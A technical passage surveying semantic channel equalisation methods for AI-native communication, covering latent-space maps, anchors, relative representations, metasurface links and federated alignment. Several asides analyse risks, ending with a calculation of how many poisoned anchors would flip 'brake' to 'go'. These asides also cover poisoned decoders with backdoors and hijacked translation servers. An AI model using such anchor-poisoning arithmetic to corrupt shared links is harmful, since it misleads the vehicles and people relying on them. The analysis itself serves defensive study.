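The codebook is also small. Each message has two complex numbers, so each map needs six and the codebook of ten maps needs 60. A neural equaliser of similar size did about 30% worse at 0 decibels, and larger equalisers never exceeded 88%. Some of the maps were redundant, since those made for the digits 0, 2 and 8 worked equally well on the digit 0.

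The method needs a correct list of which regions correspond. If the list assigned odd digits to the receiver's "even" region, the fitting procedure would use that region as its target and ρ would still indicate success.

### Where to draw the regions

The list of regions also limits what the link can convey. *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* explores this with a game on a grid. The sender sees where a treasure lies and transmits two numbers, and the receiver moves right, down, left or up. The simplest partition has one region for each move. But if the treasure is below and to the right, two moves are equally good, and chance differences in training decide which one the receiver prefers. The regions then have ragged borders and are hard to align.

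The paper instead groups messages by the estimated value of all four moves, using k-means clustering. Eight groups worked best, four for single moves and four for pairs of equally good ones. With only four or six groups, the equaliser did worse than the simple partition, because some single moves had no group of their own and the link could not convey them. Finer partitions require more maps. This codebook needs one for every pair of source and target regions, so going from four regions to eight raises the number from 16 to 64.

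Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024), in *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, used the same kind of game to compare two ways of choosing a map. One aims for the region with the matching meaning. The other also considers the value Q of the action a_j that each target region would trigger, given what the sender observes, o:

T* = argmax_T Σ_i u_i Σ_j ρ_ij(T) · Q(a_j, o)

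This second rule led the receiver to the treasure in fewer steps. It accepts a wrong reading if the resulting action is good, which suits a game with one purpose. If a car also stored the messages to map hazards, it would store the wrong readings.

### Linear maps for whole pictures

Pannacci and colleagues tested several equalisers on their two DeepJSCC systems, which differed only in their random seeds. The simplest is a single matrix F, which need not be orthogonal. With N anchors and channel noise of covariance Σ, the best matrix is

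F = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + NΣ)⁻¹

The noise term keeps F from greatly amplifying directions in which the signal is weak. The team also tried small neural networks, including convolutional ones, and fitted each equaliser with 1 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 anchors.

With 10,000 anchors and a clear channel, every equaliser turned the pair's meaningless output into pictures close to those of a matched pair. Convolutional equalisers produced good pictures with only a few anchors, while the matrix needed many more. But in very heavy noise, only the matrix preserved recognisable details in the example picture.

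The sizes of the maps explain much of this. At the compression ratio used, a 96-by-96-pixel picture becomes 9,216 real numbers, so F has about 85 million entries. A convolutional layer with 16 channels and 5-by-5 filters has only about 6,400 weights, because it applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. Such a layer suits convolutional encoders but might fit two unrelated designs less well.

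*SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the representations that 1,697 vision models produce for eight image collections, so that researchers can test alignment across many model designs. In its comparison on CIFAR-10, a linear map gave higher accuracy and smaller errors than two alternatives for every pair of models tested, especially when the message was short. The pairs came from only two families of models, so this is good evidence for trying a linear map first, but not for expecting it to perform best everywhere.

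### Describing a message by its anchors

Two endpoints can also avoid fitting a map between them. Relative representations, the method that Moschella and colleagues used to compare latent spaces, describe a point z by its similarity to each of K anchors:

r = (s(z, a₁), s(z, a₂), …, s(z, a_K))

Each end computes the anchor points a₁ to a_K with its own encoder. The old encoder placed the stopped car at 20 degrees. The updated encoder places it at 70 degrees, and its anchors for "brake" and "go" at 50 and 140. The car is therefore 20 and 70 degrees from the anchors, and the sender transmits the cosine similarities, cos 20° = 0.94 and cos 70° = 0.34. The receiver's anchors are at 0 and 90 degrees, so the point with the same similarities is (0.94, 0.34), the car's original position. This cancels the rotation without either end having to calculate it. If one end stores the anchors in the wrong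 order, the receiver reconstructs (0.34, 0.94) instead and reads "go".

With more dimensions, the receiver has to search for a point whose similarities match the message. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* does this by gradient descent, with up to 1,000 steps per message. For cosine similarity, a single matrix multiplication gives an approximate answer, but this method became less reliable with many anchors.

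The paper tested pretrained image encoders and separately trained classifiers on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset. Accuracy rose with the number of anchors, but each extra anchor lengthens the message by one number. To choose anchors, the sender grouped its latent points into clusters, and each end averaged its representations of five pictures from each cluster. This worked better than random anchors in almost every test. A more powerful encoder sometimes gave a receiver better results than the one the receiver had trained with.

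Pannacci and colleagues tested a related method called a Parseval frame equaliser. The sender writes its anchor points as the rows of a matrix X_A and normalises them:

G_A = X_A(X_AᵀX_A)^(−1/2)

The receiver computes G_B in the same way from its own anchor points. The sender transmits G_A x, and the receiver multiplies the result by G_Bᵀ. If the receiver's latent space is the sender's turned by O, then G_B = G_A Oᵀ, and the received point is

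G_Bᵀ G_A x = O · G_Aᵀ G_A x = Ox

which is where the receiver's own encoder would have put it. On a channel at 20 decibels, this method reached a picture quality of about 30 decibels with roughly 1,000 transmitted numbers.

This design also eases the timing problem of updates, because G_A depends only on the sender's encoder. After an update, the sender can re-encode the anchors and recompute G_A without involving the receiver. Both ends still need the same anchors in the same order, as *Over-the-Air Semantic Alignment with Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (2025) states for its version of the method.

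### Correcting the radio channel at the same time

A radio link distorts the signal physically as well, and an equaliser can correct both distortions together. *Latent Space Alignment for AI-Native MIMO Semantic Communications* (2025) does this for links with several antennas at each end. The 2025 design by Hüttebräucker and colleagues adds a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel whose elements reflect radio waves with adjustable phase shifts. With C for the correction at the sender, H for the radio channel including the panel, and T for the correction at the receiver, the equaliser minimises

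(1/N) · ‖Y − T H C X‖² + tr(TΣTᴴ)

subject to a limit on transmitted power. The first term is the error on the anchors, and the second is the noise that reaches the decoder. The algorithm improves T, C and the panel's settings in turn.

In the experiment, the sender's encoder produced 768 numbers for each CIFAR-10 picture, while the receiver's classifier was trained on the 384 numbers produced by a different encoder. The link carried 64 complex numbers per picture, and the algorithm used 5,000 anchors. An obstacle blocked the direct path, so the signal travelled via the panel. With the largest panel and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, accuracy exceeded 90%. The best method that aligned the encoders and corrected for the radio channel separately reached about 50%.

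By their formulas, the linear version takes about 294,000 arithmetic operations per picture at this message length, and the neural version takes about 1.1 million before pruning. The linear version was more accurate below −5 decibels and needed fewer anchors, but the neural version did better in most other conditions.

Because the equaliser combines the corrections, it can go out of date in two ways. In another test, the team fitted it to a clear path and then blocked that path. Accuracy fell to 10%, the chance level for ten classes, although neither the encoder nor the decoder had changed. Ten steps of adjusting only the panel restored much of the accuracy, and with a large enough panel the linear version did better than before.

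### Many endpoints, one reference

Most work on equalisation considers a single pair of endpoints. If n endpoints all communicate with one another and each direction has its own map, they need n(n − 1) maps. Alternatively, each endpoint can have one map to a common reference space and one back, which requires 2n maps in total.

| Endpoints | Separate maps for every direction | Maps to and from a common reference | Maps to refit when one endpoint changes |
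|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 18 separate, or 2 with a reference |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 198 separate, or 2 with a reference |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 2,000 | 1,998 separate, or 2 with a reference |

Orthogonal maps halve these numbers, because transposing such a matrix reverses it.

The effect of a wrong reference depends on what is wrong with it. Let M_i be the orthogonal map from endpoint i to the reference, so that a message from i to j passes through M_jᵀM_i. If the whole reference turns by R and every endpoint refits to it, the message passes through

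(RM_j)ᵀ(RM_i) = M_jᵀRᵀRM_i = M_jᵀM_i

and nothing changes. Even a reference that exchanges "brake" and "go" does no harm to messages that merely pass through it. The harm begins when a device reads the reference space directly. For example, a new car that learns its decoder from the reference's labels would learn "brake" and "go" the wrong way round.

Inconsistent references do more damage than one endpoint's false maps. Ten endpoints communicate in 90 directions. A false map between a single pair affects one direction, and an endpoint with false maps in both directions misreads everyone and is misread by everyone, which affects 18. If five endpoints fit their maps to an old version of the reference and five to a version turned by 50 degrees, 50 directions connect endpoints with different references. If the reference gives two meanings the same point, every pair loses the distinction. *Over-the-Air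 Semantic Alignment via Dual Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (2026) chooses its anchors by clustering pictures in a single reference model, so a distinction missing from that model might also be missing from the anchors.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Grimaldi, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Network Sheaves for AI-native Semantic Communication*, aligned ten pretrained image classifiers using a shared dictionary of 384 basic vectors and an orthogonal map for each link. They kept only links whose relative error was below a threshold. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed high when each message used about 70 of the 384 vectors. With fewer vectors, the classifiers were easier to align, but accuracy fell quickly because the common code was too generic for the task. *Heterogeneity-Aware Belief Synchronization for Semantic Communication in AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) describes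 a system that puts translation models on edge servers and exchanges updates only when necessary. It reports low alignment error in a case study, but anyone who controlled one of these servers could alter the meaning of messages on many links at once.

### Aligning endpoints while they train

D'Acunto, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Sheaf-Based Federated Representation Learning*, combine alignment with federated training. Their endpoints keep separate models and exchange only the representations of shared anchors. In each round, two neighbours i and j solve a Procrustes problem to find the map V between their latent spaces. Each then trains its encoder on its own task plus a penalty proportional to

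‖A_i − V A_j‖² / K

where A_i and A_j hold their representations of the K anchors. The maps can connect spaces of different sizes.

D'Acunto and colleagues tested four endpoints on CIFAR-10, with representations of between 8 and 64 numbers. Each endpoint trained on only some of the classes, but the 4,096 anchors covered all of them. The table gives the percentage of one endpoint's messages that another classified correctly, both for models trained independently, with maps fitted afterwards, and for models aligned during training.

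| Data and classes | Maps fitted afterwards | Aligned during training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all of the receiver's classes | 73.0 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-10, classes the sender never trained on | 36.2 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10, classes both trained on | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST), all of the receiver's classes | 93.9 | 99.2 |
| FEMNIST, classes the sender never trained on | 85.3 | 99.1 |

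On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the endpoints' own tasks fell only slightly, from 92.0% to 91.7%. The main drawback is the amount of communication required. A full exchange of 4,096 anchors takes 262,144 numbers per neighbour for the endpoint with the longest representation.

The large gain on unfamiliar classes shows that the anchors transfer new knowledge as well as align existing knowledge. An encoder that has never trained on dogs learns from its neighbours how to represent them. A neighbour's poisoned representation of stopped cars could presumably spread the same way, and the error would then be in the honest encoder, where refitting the map can't remove it.

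The version in the table may add to this risk because, for each anchor, it mainly moves the endpoint with the less confident classifier towards the other. This is sensible among honest endpoints, since confidence often reflects experience, but an attacker could train a model to be especially confident about the pictures whose meaning they want to change.

### What alignment leaves unrepaired

Like a new decoder, a map cannot separate meanings that the encoder has merged. Alignment also reproduces whatever the receiver has learned. Suppose the receiver's encoder and decoder have learned from poisoned data to swap "brake" and "go". The receiver then places the stopped car at (0, 1) and the clear road at (1, 0), so correctly paired anchors give the same matrix Y as the swapped labels did. The fit is perfect, but the receiver reads an honest sender's "brake" as "go" even though nobody has tampered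 with the anchors.

Backdoors are less predictable because a clean encoder may not send marked pictures to the part of the latent space where a poisoned decoder produces its planted output. Pairing the two could disable the backdoor by accident, unless the anchors used to fit the map included marked pictures, so that it learned where to send them.

Repairs go out of date as well. If the encoder turns by 3 degrees with each update and the receiver keeps its original map, the receiver will read "brake" as "go" after the sixteenth update. Refitting the map uses bandwidth. Sending 768 numbers for each of 5,000 anchors, as in the experiment with the reflecting panel, takes as much capacity as sending 30,000 of that link's compressed messages. Each refit also gives an attacker another chance to supply false anchors.

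The equalisation experiments described here all used correctly matched anchors. D'Acunto and colleagues list correct matching among their assumptions, and nobody appears to have tested these methods against deliberately poisoned anchors. The two-word code suggests what such a test might find. If a share f of the "brake" anchors point to "go", a least-squares linear map sends "brake" to (1 − f, f), which crosses the border into "go" when f exceeds one half. If 50 of 5,000 anchors show "brake", the attacker needs to alter 26. The average squared error across all anchors would then be about 0.005, or half a per cent of the signal's power.
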